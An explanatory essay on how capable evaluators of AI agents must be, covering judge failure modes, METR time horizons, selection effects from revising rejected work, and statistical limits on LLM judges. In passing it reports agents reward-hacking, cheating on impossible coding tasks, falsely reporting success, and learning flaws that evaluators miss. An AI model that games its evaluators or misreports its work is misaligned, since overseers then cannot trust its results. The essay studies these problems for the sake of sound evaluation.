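# Who evaluates the evaluator: how capable an evaluator of AI agents must be, and how far its verdicts can be trusted

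## The parts of an evaluation and the ways a verdict can be wrong

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files, running commands and searching the web. An evaluation of an agent is a procedure that ends in a verdict on what the agent did. The verdict may be a pass or a fail, a score, or a preference for one piece of work over another. Companies use these verdicts to choose between models and to decide whether to accept an agent's work, and developers use them in training to decide what to reinforce.

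Suppose a village hall committee asks a coding agent to build a small web application for booking the hall. Its main requirement is that two groups can't book the same hour. The agent builds the application and reports that bookings work. A test suite, a program that runs the application and compares the results with the expected ones, passes all twenty of its checks. A language model then reads the code and the agent's summary and also returns a pass. That evening the choir books Thursday at seven, and ten minutes later the chess club books the same hour. The application accepted both bookings because it stored each one only in the visitor's own browser, not in a shared database.

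The coding agent is the *subject*, the AI system whose work or behaviour the committee wants judged. An *evaluator* is whatever gives a verdict. The hall application had two, the test suite and the language model, and an evaluator that is a language model is called a *judge*. People are evaluators too, and were the usual standard before the other kinds came into use. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers came to use all three. Human judgement is slow and expensive, and human graders disagree with one another. Programs are fast and consistent, but they need a task where a rule or a known answer defines success. Judges took over much of the open-ended work because they can follow written instructions about quality as quickly and cheaply as a machine.

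You and colleagues write the simplest kind of judge as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the thing under evaluation, *C* is the material that comes with it (grading criteria, examples, parts of a log), and *ŷ* is the verdict. The verdict can depend only on *x*, *C* and what the model learned in training. In the hall example, *x* was the code and the summary, and *C* was the committee's request. Neither included what a second visitor would see on the screen. The survey contrasts this kind of judge with an "agentic" one, which makes at least one check of its own, such as opening a file or running the code, and uses the finding in its verdict. Asking the same model for the same overall score five times and taking a vote does not make a judge agentic.

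The *harness* is everything besides the subject and the evaluator that helps produce the score: the wording of the task, the computer the agent worked on, the tools, the prompts, the scoring code and the logs. A test suite counts as an evaluator because it gives a verdict, but the script that collects and adds up its results belongs to the harness.

*Ground truth* is the correct verdict, or the best available substitute, such as careful labels from experts. For the hall application, the ground truth is "fail", and anyone with two browsers could establish that in a minute. If an agent has worked for several days on an unfamiliar system, an expert might need days to establish the ground truth, and two experts might still disagree.

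### Four causes of a wrong verdict

The record of the hall evaluation shows two passes but not how they came about. Several quite different sequences of events would have produced the same record.

Perhaps the judge lacked *capacity*, meaning the skill, knowledge, time, information and tools an evaluator can bring to a verdict. The agent had used a storage library whose save command writes to the visitor's browser unless the programmer changes a setting. The judge read every line of the code but did not know the library well enough to spot the problem, and rereading the code more carefully would not have helped.

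Information and tools deserve as much attention as skill in evaluating an agent, because an agent changes things outside the text it writes. You and colleagues point to files, database records, the state of the screen and the results of running code, none of which a judge confined to *x* and *C* can inspect. A log can look complete and still contradict them. The survey adds that a judge may lack knowledge, such as the document it needs to check whether a recommended drug dose matches current prescribing information. Without it, the judge relies on its prior beliefs and may reject a valid approach merely because the approach is new. A lack of capacity can therefore produce wrong fails as well as wrong passes. Programs can lack capacity too. If all twenty checks in the test suite used a single browser, no number of runs would have exposed the double booking.

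The judge might instead have missed the fault because it did not check. Suppose it had a browser and an instruction to try the main feature, but it only opened the front page, found a calendar, wrote a paragraph about the clean layout and returned a pass. It could have opened a second browser, which would have exposed the fault at once. A tired human reviewer can skip a check in the same way, and so can a test suite if somebody has switched off its slow tests.

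The judge might also have found the fault but been inclined to approve. It might have tried the booking from a second browser, seen that Thursday at seven was still free, described this in its notes as a limitation for a later version to address, and passed the application anyway. The agent's confident summary might have swayed it, it might have been the same model as the agent, or its prompt might have asked for encouraging feedback. A human reviewer might be lenient because they want the project to ship on Friday.

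The remaining possibility is that the evaluator worked correctly and the harness caused the error. The judge may have found the double booking and written that the application "does not pass", but a script searched the answer for the word "pass" and recorded a pass. Or the environment may still have contained a shared database from another agent's attempt, so bookings carried over while the judge was watching but not once the committee installed the application on a clean machine.

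Faults of this sort occur in serious evaluations. When METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228, it also removed 15 old tasks and updated 53 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Usually the task had a confusing description or errors in its scoring function, or an agent could easily "reward-hack" it, meaning get the score without doing what the task was for. METR also changed its evaluation software and compared five models on the same tasks under both systems. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old system, although the models themselves had not changed. The effect was modest. The estimate for o3 went from 94 minutes under the old system to 78 under the new one, well inside the margin of error.

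Of these four causes, only "could not tell" concerns capacity. An evaluator far more skilled than its subject can still skip the check or excuse the fault, or a script can garble its correct answer. Replacing the judge with a stronger model may therefore not correct the verdict.

Missing capacity is a little hard to separate from a bad harness, since whoever builds the harness also chooses the judge's tools. A workable rule is that the judge lacked capacity if it didn't have something a correct verdict required, such as a browser. If it had a browser that showed content left over from another attempt, the fault was in the harness, which gave the judge false material.

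The causes also combine. In the hall example, perhaps the most likely explanation is that the test suite could not detect the fault and the judge did not check for it. The committee took the second pass as confirmation of the first, although neither evaluator had tested the feature that mattered.

### What vouches for the second evaluator?

After the double booking, the committee might bring in another evaluator to check the judge, such as a stronger model or a retired programmer from the village. But the programmer may not know the storage library either. He may skim, he may be swayed by the judge's fluent explanation, or the committee may send him the wrong files. Whoever checks the judge can go wrong in all the ways the judge can, and so can a third evaluator brought in to check the programmer.

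This is the *regress*, in which trusting an evaluator requires a check, trusting that check requires another, and so on, with no obvious place to stop. The committee learned the truth because two groups booked the same hour, but the evaluation was meant to reveal it before that happened.

### Longer tasks and scarcer answers

The problem is a nuisance for a forty-minute job, but agents now take on much longer ones. METR's best-known measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Each model's horizon is estimated from many separate verdicts about whether an agent succeeded. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours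 on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

An evaluator who checked a 27-hour piece of work by redoing it would need more than three working days for a single verdict. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks that can be scored in large numbers only because their answers are checkable.

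The full title of the METR report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and part of the difficulty arises even when answers can be checked. To measure a time horizon, an evaluator needs to know how long each task takes a person as well as the correct verdict. The January version of METR's task collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with human times measured for only five and estimated for the other 26. METR wrote then that the collection already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Harder tasks cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

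*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor holds for the newest tasks, a reported horizon of 27 hours could mean anything from about 12 to 62 hours. The trend therefore looks much more reliable than the horizons themselves, though it could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

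Work with no checkable answer is the larger difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an explainer on the measure, acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and that no algorithm can score whether they are done successfully. It also reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The hall application is a small example, since it passes every automatic check but no user would accept it.

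Results from actual workplaces support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. This is compatible with the 27-hour figure, because an employer's standard covers a good deal that a scoring program never checks. A model can therefore pass one and fail the other without either verdict being wrong.

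METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Another asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Newsroom America links this weakness to training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can confirm success there, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to appear. METR also found that models had improved on its hard-to-score tasks.

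Designing an evaluation and grading an argument are both part of an evaluator's work. Going by these two tasks, models were weaker at evaluating than at the programming that evaluators now have to judge. METR's own researchers judged the AI-designed evaluations, and no program could confirm that they had scored them correctly.

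## How capable the evaluator has to be

METR's researchers could reject the AI-designed evaluations because they know how to design evaluations themselves. If models become better at this than they are, it is less clear how far the researchers' verdict can be trusted. This worry leads to the general claim that an evaluator has to be more capable than whatever it judges. The argument for this claim has three premises.

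1. To give a correct verdict, an evaluator has to tell good work from bad.
2. A subject more capable than its evaluator can produce flaws that the evaluator cannot see.
3. Pressure to win the evaluator's approval selects for those flaws.

If all three hold, an evaluator weaker than its subject will eventually pass bad work, and will pass more of it the harder someone pushes the subject to win approval.

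The first premise is close to a definition. The second describes only a possibility, since a strong subject may well do honest, sound work for a weak evaluator. The third gives a reason to expect that possibility, without assuming ill will. A developer who trains an agent on an evaluator's verdicts reinforces whatever passed. The agent loses reward only for the flaws the evaluator notices, so the flaws the evaluator misses survive over many rounds.

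New agents arrive every few months, while a test suite or a judge stays the same unless someone updates it. If a sufficiently capable agent can game any fixed evaluator, the evaluator has to improve at least as fast as the agents do, and human reviewers can't improve at will. Some people add that even a short period in which an agent is ahead of its evaluator would be fatal, because the agent could use it to make its lead permanent. That might be true of a powerful agent working against its overseers, but it is hardly true of a hall booking application, which the committee can still reject next week.

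Another version, which is more about information than skill, requires the evaluator to be strictly better informed than the subject. Suppose the hall agent, while browsing, found another village's booking system and copied 300 lines that the licence forbids anyone to reuse. A judge could be a far better programmer than the agent and still see nothing wrong, because the code itself is good. It would have to search all public code to discover the copying unaided, but with the agent's browsing log it would only need to open one page.

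Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) doubts that people who understand little of it can hand it over to an AI. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert explains that nobody can draw such lines, but the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle.

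Such a client may misunderstand a truthful answer, or accept work that only looks right from an expert who has learned to conceal problems. She may not even have hired an expert, because it takes some expertise to tell one from a confident impostor. Choosing which behaviour to prompt for or reinforce in an AI is like hiring, and a lack of expertise makes it difficult for the same reason. She also doesn't notice that anything has gone wrong, so she can't use the usual method of seeing what fails and fixing it.

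Wentworth's remedy is for the client to learn more about the field. He expects even partial knowledge to help, so a client who understands half the field would catch more errors than one who understands none of it. The essay relies on analogy and has no measurements, but this point seems right, and it weakens the general claim. If partial understanding helps, an evaluator doesn't suddenly become worthless when the agent it evaluates becomes more capable than it is.

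### Capacity is not one scale

An agent can be called "more capable than its evaluator" only if agents and evaluators can be ranked in a single order, and they can't always be. In an artificial example, one agent can fool a very strong evaluator. A program of a few lines compares the code of each agent it judges with the code of that one agent, fails any match, and passes everything else. Almost any other agent could get bad work past this program, so it belongs near the bottom of any sensible ranking, but the agent that fools the strong evaluator can't fool it.

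Nobody would use such a program, because it would also fail that agent's good work. But it shows that the difficulty of fooling an evaluator depends on which agent is trying.

The hall committee is a more ordinary case. Its treasurer can't program, but he can open two browsers and book the same hour twice, a test the judge didn't run. If the application let any visitor download members' phone numbers, the treasurer would probably never find out, while the judge might see the problem in a single line of code. So it makes little sense to ask which of them is the more capable evaluator of the application.

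How much this weakens the argument depends on how evenly capability extends across skills. If a subject were ahead of its evaluator by the same distance in every skill, a single ranking would be enough. METR's November results suggest a more uneven profile, with models stronger at programming than at evaluating. This unevenness may not last, so relying on it for long would be unwise.

### Finding a tree and checking one

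A second objection is that people regularly delegate work they couldn't do themselves, and much of the economy depends on it. They can often do this because checking a result takes less ability than producing it. A review published under Wentworth's essay makes the same objection, and argues that people with correct solutions convince more people than those with wrong ones, which wouldn't happen if ideas were as hard to check as to invent.

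A result from November 2026 is a good test of the objection. Suppose a county wants to join its villages by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every village is called a minimum spanning tree. To check a proposed network, an engineer takes each link that the proposal leaves out and traces the route between its two ends through the proposed cables. The proposal is the cheapest possible unless an omitted link costs less than some cable on its route, in which case swapping the two would save money.

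Suppose that among three villages, the link A–B costs 1, B–C costs 2 and A–C costs 3. Someone proposes building A–B and A–C. The route from B to C then uses A–C, which costs 3, while the omitted link B–C costs only 2. The proposal is therefore wrong, and the engineer has also found the improvement, which is to replace A–C with B–C.

For a long time, checking a tree was easier than finding one. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes what researchers could do at that stage. They could check a tree in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network, with deterministic methods, which make no random choices. They could also find a tree in linear time if the method made random choices, but they did not know whether a deterministic method could do it by comparing prices alone.

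*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) settled a question that had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson quotes the researchers' account that an AI model, 6.2 Astra, generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem.

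So three people could check an idea they had not been able to produce. Their task was harder than the county engineer's. The engineer checks one tree, while they had to check a proof that a method finds the right tree on every network, always in linear time. They had the training to follow such a proof, which a treasurer with two browsers would have struggled to do. Evaluating the method still took a lot of ability, though less than inventing it.

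Mathematical work is also unusually easy to evaluate, because a proof sets out its reasons one step at a time. A program can even check a proof that no person understands. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that this happened with some of the results OpenAI released in October 2026.

In other work, checking can be harder than doing the work. A programmer can plant a back door with one line, but a code reviewer who wants to rule out back doors has to understand every line. For a related reason, the reviewer of Wentworth's essay expects to get useful alignment research from an AI only by moving one step at a time, with strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

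### The requirement as a margin

The two objections weaken the original requirement. An evaluator needs to find the faults that this subject is likely to leave in this piece of work, with the time, information and tools it actually has, but it doesn't need to be more capable than the subject in general.

Let *p(f)* be the chance that the subject's work contains fault *f*, and let *c(f)* be the chance that the evaluator rejects the work if it does. The second number is the evaluator's *catch rate* for that fault. If a piece of work has at most one fault, the chance that a bad piece gets through is

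$$M = \sum_f p(f)\,\bigl(1 - c(f)\bigr)$$

The *margin* is the rate of missed faults the user can tolerate, minus *M*. A positive margin means the evaluator is capable enough for the task, whatever its rank elsewhere.

Suppose that agents of the kind the committee hired leave the double-booking fault in 20% of their applications and expose phone numbers in another 10%. The treasurer, who can't program and tests with two browsers, always catches the double booking but never the exposed numbers, so he misses a fault in 10% of applications. The skilled judge, which reads only the code, catches the double booking a fifth of the time and the exposed numbers nine times in ten, so it misses a fault in 17% of applications (16% and 1%). If the committee can accept missed faults in at most 5% of applications, neither evaluator is good enough alone. If it rejects an application whenever either one objects,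 the figure falls to 1%, because the treasurer catches every double booking the judge misses.

An evaluator's time can matter as much as its skill. Reviewers at scientific conferences are researchers who could often have done similar work themselves, yet their verdicts are unstable. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Conferences often assign papers to reviewers who don't know the particular topic, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. A reviewer with general competence and a few free hours may be barely equipped to judge a paper that took months to produce.

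### What happens to the rejected drafts

The formula also shows why it is a mistake to measure an evaluator once and trust the figure afterwards. The evaluator may still catch each kind of fault at the same rate while the agent's mix of faults changes, and pressure to win approval shifts that mix toward the faults the evaluator is most likely to miss.

A reviewer gets 100 drafts, of which 50 are flawed. He passes all the good ones and catches 90% of the flawed ones, so he rejects 45 drafts and accepts 55. Five of the accepted drafts are flawed, or about 9%, down from 50% before the review.

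Suppose he sends the 45 rejected drafts back with comments, and the subject revises each one until he accepts it. Half of the revisions repair the flaw and the rest only hide it, for example by moving an awkward result to an appendix or deleting the sentence that revealed it. All 100 drafts eventually pass, and on average 27.5 of them are bad (the 5 he missed at first and 22.5 with hidden flaws). His catch rate on first drafts is still 90%, and his records look excellent because the subject revised every rejected draft to his satisfaction.

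Write *q* for the share of first drafts that are flawed, *c* for the catch rate on first drafts and *h* for the share of revisions that hide the flaw. If the reviewer discards what he rejects, the bad share of the accepted work is *q*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *qc*). If he sends it back until it passes, the bad share is

$$q(1-c) + qch$$

| What happens to rejected drafts | Bad share with a 90% catch rate | Bad share with a 99% catch rate |
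|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Revised, one revision in ten hides the flaw | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Revised, half of the revisions hide the flaw | 27.5% | 25.3% |

A better catch rate removes nearly all the bad work if the reviewer discards what he rejects, but it makes almost no difference if he sends that work back and half of the revisions hide the flaw. Even a reviewer who caught every flaw in the first drafts would then end up with 25 bad pieces of work. More capability helps in this case mainly if it lets him detect the hidden flaws, which lowers *h*, and tests on first drafts don't measure that ability.

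In this example, the reviewer could avoid the problem by asking for a completely fresh draft without giving comments. If fresh drafts are flawed as often as the first ones and in the same ways, 9.1% of the drafts he accepts will be flawed, however many he orders. But he also gives up the 22.5 repairs that his comments would have produced. And if a developer then trains the subject on the accepted drafts, the training will again push it toward flaws this reviewer misses, because all 5 flawed drafts he accepted contain such flaws.

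### Work without a crisp test

The county engineer has a test that settles whether a network is the cheapest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about work for which nobody has such a test. It examines a plan to let AI agents take over more and more alignment research. In each round, agents and people together would estimate how likely the next generation of agents is to be safe, and those agents would then help with the following round.

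Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it, and *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. The difficult ones are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of another.

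Combining evidence is difficult in the same way. Ten papers might each support the conclusion that a new agent is safe, and each might have a one in five chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if they are independent, but one in five if they all depend on the same assumption about how agents work. An evaluator could check each paper, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident in the conclusion. Research done by AI agents makes this more likely, because agents that share training data and internal parameters tend to share assumptions.

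Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer might miss it only because no human colleague had ever made it. Evaluators normally rely heavily on their experience with human errors, and that experience helps less with agents. In the longer run, some research may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

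Most sciences can survive weak evaluators because later experiments expose their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. With a very capable agent, people might discover that a safety verdict was wrong only after they had deployed the agent and it was already causing harm. This extends Wentworth's complaint that clients can't learn from failures they don't notice to failures they notice too late.

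This argument is about the future, and the evidence for it is still limited. The paper cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present, but predicts that they will become harder to catch as the work becomes harder to verify.

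### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues had agents do research of roughly this sort and had unusually well-prepared evaluators judge the results. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a certain type of model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

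The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, criticized its argument as "proof by example" because the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no signal of the kind could work.

Nguyen and his fellow reviewer had spent months working on the same questions, which gave them about as good a margin as an evaluator of open-ended research can hope for. Each review still took days, which is one reason the study covers only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question, so they may have been somewhat biased towards rejection. The faults they describe are serious enough that this bias probably didn't decide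 the outcome.

The agents also had AI reviewers. One was a subagent, a separate helper that saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. For example, the expert on the personas paper wrote that the main traits under study "appear hand-picked", and the subagent made the same criticism. This counts against the general claim, since the subagent found serious weaknesses in the paper without first doing months of expert work.

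This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Kirgis and colleagues say they cannot establish how accurate the AI reviewers were. To do so, they would also have needed some good papers, to measure the *acceptance rate*, the share of good work that an evaluator passes. The AI reviews also listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

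The agents mostly responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without changing the underlying research. When one outside AI reviewer, more lenient than the rest, recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. But the researchers read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. In the selection example, half of all revisions were assumed to hide the flaw for the sake of the arithmetic, but in these two projects the true share seems to have been close to zero. However, nobody had trained these agents against these particular reviewers, and according to the argument, that kind of training should cause the most trouble.

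### Ability is only part of the catch rate

Suppose the hall committee does everything right. It hires a strong judge and gives it two browsers, the documentation for the storage library and a whole hour. The judge could now find the double booking, but its catch rate also depends on what it does with that ability:

$$c(f) = a(f)\; e(f)\; r(f)$$

Here *a* is the chance that the evaluator would find the fault if it looked properly, *e* is the chance that it does look properly, and *r* is the chance that it rejects the work once it has found the fault.

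A judge with *a* = 0.9, *e* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.8 catches 43% of the double bookings. Replacing it with a judge of perfect ability but the same *e* and *r* raises the figure to 48%, while getting the old judge to open the second browser every time raises it to 72%.

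## What a gap in capacity costs

A catch rate shows how much bad work gets past an evaluator. Someone who wants to score an agent, for example by the share of several thousand tasks it completed correctly, must also consider the good work that the evaluator rejects. Experts could label a few hundred of those tasks correctly at great expense, while the evaluator could label all of them cheaply. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) calculated how many expert labels the evaluator can save, which depends heavily on whether it makes more mistakes than the agent.

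The calculation needs the subject's true score *b*, which is the share of its work that is good, the judge's acceptance rate *p*, and its catch rate *q* for bad work of every kind. If the judge's verdicts stand in for the truth, the reported score is wrong by the *judge bias*:

$$JB = (1-q)(1-b) - (1-p)\,b$$

Bad work that the judge passes raises the reported score, and good work that it rejects lowers it. Suppose experts label 1,000 of an agent's tasks and a judge gives its own verdict on each:

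| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Bad work | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Here *b* = 0.8, *p* = 0.85 and *q* = 0.6. The judge agrees with the experts on 800 tasks, an agreement rate of 0.80. It reports a score of 76%, a bias of −0.04. The bias is much smaller than the 20% error rate because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

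The judge's errors don't cancel out for someone with a single piece of work, like the hall committee. Before the judge evaluates it, an application from this agent has an 80% chance of being good. A pass raises that to 89%, and a rejection lowers it to 50%, so a rejected application is as likely to be good as bad.

### Correcting the judge with true labels

Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the bias. After a million of them the judge's score would simply settle at 76%. The usual remedy is *prediction-powered inference*, which measures the bias on a small labelled sample and subtracts it. With *N* cheap verdicts and *n* further tasks that have both a verdict and a true label, the estimate is

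$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

where *s* is 1 if the work is good and *s̃* is 1 if the judge passes it. In the example this gives 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80. The estimate is right on average whatever is wrong with the judge, and nobody has to find out why the judge errs.

The corrected estimate is right on average but imprecise. This judge disagrees with the experts on a fifth of the tasks, so the measured bias varies a good deal from one labelled sample to the next. A comparison of the variances shows that 1,000 labels used to correct the judge are only as precise as about 806 labels used alone, so the user would have done better to ignore the judge.

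The way to avoid this loss is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the labels. The best weight on the corrected estimate here is about 0.39. With the best weight, each true label does the work of several, or of slightly more than one, and Dorner and colleagues call this multiplier the *sample efficiency factor*. It can't exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{(p-a)^2}{a(1-a)}$$

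where *a* is the share of work the judge passes and *ρ* is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. The square, *ρ*², is the share of the variation in the truth that the verdicts account for. For this judge it is 4 × 0.09² / (0.76 × 0.24), or about 0.18, and the factor is about 1.22. So 1,000 true labels do the work of about 1,220, however many verdicts the user buys. Ten thousand verdicts already bring the figure to 1,193, and another ninety thousand add only about 20.

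Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator can do better than this one without modeling which tasks the judge gets wrong.

### Why the labels at most double in value

The main theorem applies to a judge that is no better than its subject, which is the case of concern in the informal argument about capacity. If the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 0.5 but no higher than the subject's score *b*, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so adding verdicts, however many, helps at most as much as doubling the number of true labels.

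For pass-or-fail verdicts, a shorter argument than the published proof gives the same limit. Agreement is at or below the subject's score exactly when at least half of the work the judge rejects is good. (In the example it is exactly half.) Let *g* be the chance that a piece of work is good given its verdict. Under the theorem's conditions, *g* is at least one half after either a pass or a rejection, so the remaining variance, *g*(1 − *g*), is at least (1 − *g*)/2. The average of 1 − *g* over all the work is the share of bad work, 1 − *b*. The average remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2, compared with an original variance of *b*(1 − *b*). The factor is the ratio of the original variance to the remaining variance, so it is at most 2*b*.

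For an agent with a score of 0.8, the limit is therefore 1.6. A judge would reach it by catching every piece of bad work and wrongly rejecting an equal amount of good work. The argument also suggests an easy way for users to check whether the theorem applies. An expert can review a random sample of the judge's rejections, and the theorem applies if half or more of them are good work.

The possible saving in labels grows gradually as the judge becomes more accurate than the subject. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to a judge that makes *ε* times as many errors as the subject, with *ε* no greater than 1, and show that it can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 2/*ε*. A judge with half the subject's errors could at best cut the number to a quarter. A tenfold reduction would require a fifth of the subject's errors or fewer, so for an agent that fails on 10% of tasks,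 the judge could be wrong on at most 2%. A judge can fall well short of these limits.

The theorem also applies to judges that aren't language models, such as badly instructed crowdworkers, and to panels of judges that vote. Voting may not make a panel more accurate than the subject, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. The best single judge clearly beat the panel on two of the three datasets, and the panel was ahead by 0.2 percentage points on the third.

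### High agreement and reversed rankings

A judge with no ability can still have a high rate of agreement with experts, the figure developers often use to justify a judge. If an agent's score is 0.9 and a judge passes nine pieces in ten at random, the judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and has no bias. Its verdicts still contain no information, and the factor is exactly 1.

Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a judge ranks subjects correctly. If a judge's agreement is *r*, its bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction, so it could rank two subjects in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). Dorner and colleagues give 85% agreement for the judges in a well-known chatbot test, which makes the required difference 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so guaranteeing the right order would require agreement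 above 99% on every model.

This is the worst case, but something close to it could plausibly happen. Suppose the judge marks a true-or-false exam with 100 questions, using its own answers as the key. Every subject correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong.

| | Questions answered correctly | Score under the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 80 | 100 |
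| Subject A | 85 | 95 |
| Subject B | 95 | 85 |
| Perfect subject | 100 | 80 |

Subject B has corrected 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes and loses a mark for each, while Subject A has corrected only 5. Better subjects therefore score worse, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this always happens under these conditions.

True labels do little to make such a judge useful. Its catch rate is zero because it makes every mistake the subject makes. The factor is at most 1.125 for any such judge, and about 1.01 for one that is right 80% of the time.

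Real subjects aren't better than their judges on every question, and most tests offer more than two answers. However, Dorner and colleagues cite earlier research in which the better of two classifiers was also mostly better on individual items. They also used answers from Llama 3 70B, a model with 79% accuracy, as the key for grading ten leading models on a multiple-choice test. This badly scrambled the ranking, though it didn't fully reverse it. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and picked its wrong answers at random, kept the order almost perfectly. Random mistakes lower every subject's score by about the same proportion, but when weaker subjects share the judge's mistakes, better subjects lose marks for answering correctly.

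### The factor in practice

Dorner and colleagues measured the factor for real judges on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the correct answers with a judge's answers. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, they replaced the experts' choices with GPT-4's. The factor stayed below two on MT-Bench, and on MMLU it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two even for judges somewhat stronger than the models they judged.

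All these models are now more than two years old, so nobody would choose them as judges today, though their age doesn't affect the theorem. MMLU is also a favourable case for the theory, because a judge that has to supply the answer is doing the same task as the model it judges. MT-Bench is closer to ordinary judging.

A judge can do a little better if it states how confident it is instead of only passing or failing each answer. When Dorner and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer, the factor rose for every subject but stayed below two for subjects about as strong as the judge or stronger. They prove that, for the correction method described above, the limit of two also holds for graded verdicts.

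In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) turns the theory into advice, suggesting that a judge is worth using when *ρ*² is at least about 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By this rule, the judge in the worked example, with its 80% agreement, isn't good enough.

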